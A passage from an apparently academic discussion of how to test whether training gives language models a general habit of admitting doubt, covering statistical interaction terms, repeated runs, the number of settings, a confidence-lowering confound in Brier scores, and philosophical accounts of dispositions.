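Here $\mu$ is the average score without the method, and $\sigma_s$ reflects how hard the setting is. The training effect $\tau$ is the average improvement across settings, and it has a minus sign because a lower Brier score is better. The interaction $\gamma_s$ is the extra improvement in a particular setting, and these extras add up to zero. The last two terms are random variation. $u_r$ affects a whole run, and $e_{rs}$ affects one run in one setting.

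Both methods have a $\tau$ of 0.05. The interactions are 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 for method A, but 0.15, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05 for method B. A general habit should produce a clear training effect with small interactions, whereas a response tied to the training setting produces large ones.

With only one trained run and one control, researchers can't separate these effects from chance. Two runs of the same method can differ because of the order of the training data or the random choices made during reinforcement learning. If this variation gives a run's score a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.028, and an improvement of 0.05 is less than twice that. With five trained runs and five controls, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.013, and the same improvement is nearly four times as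 large. Testing more questions wouldn't help, because the same runs would answer them. Several studies in earlier sections, including OpenAI's trait training, report no repeated runs.

The number of settings tested also matters. If a model showed a habit in only half of all new situations, it would still show it in all of three randomly chosen settings one time in eight. With ten settings, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

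Method A's results could still come from a general drop in confidence. Suppose that in every setting tested, the original model states 90% confidence in each answer but is right 68% of the time. Lowering every rating by 22 points would improve its Brier score by about 0.05 in each setting without making it any better at recognizing errors. The evaluator can check for this by adding a setting in which the original model is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. The same 22-point drop would worsen the score there by about 0.05, while a model that had learned to judge its answers should still be about 95% confident.

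### Does anything matter except behavior?

Whether a disposition lies behind a model's behavior matters to users, even though they only encounter the behavior, because evaluators never see every possible situation. If evaluators had tested methods A and B only on medical questions in the training format, they would have chosen B, and a user with a question about a lease would have gained nothing. A user would have no practical reason to prefer one of two models only if both would behave identically in every possible situation.

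Dispositions concern untested cases as well as tested ones, even for philosophers who think a disposition is only a pattern of responses. The objection overlooks this because it equates behavior with behavior that someone has already tested. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describes Schwitzgebel's contrast between "superficial" accounts of belief, which identify it with such a pattern, and "deep" ones, which identify it with whatever causes the pattern. Evaluators of language models don't have to choose between them, because on either account a model with a disposition to admit doubt should do so in suitable situations that no one has tried yet.

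This also limits how much weight internal evidence deserves. If researchers found a clear internal signal of doubt in a model that kept giving confident wrong answers about leases, they should judge the model's habits by its answers. The signal is useful because researchers might be able to use it to predict such failures before anyone asks about a lease. They can check this by recording their predictions for a new setting before they run the test.
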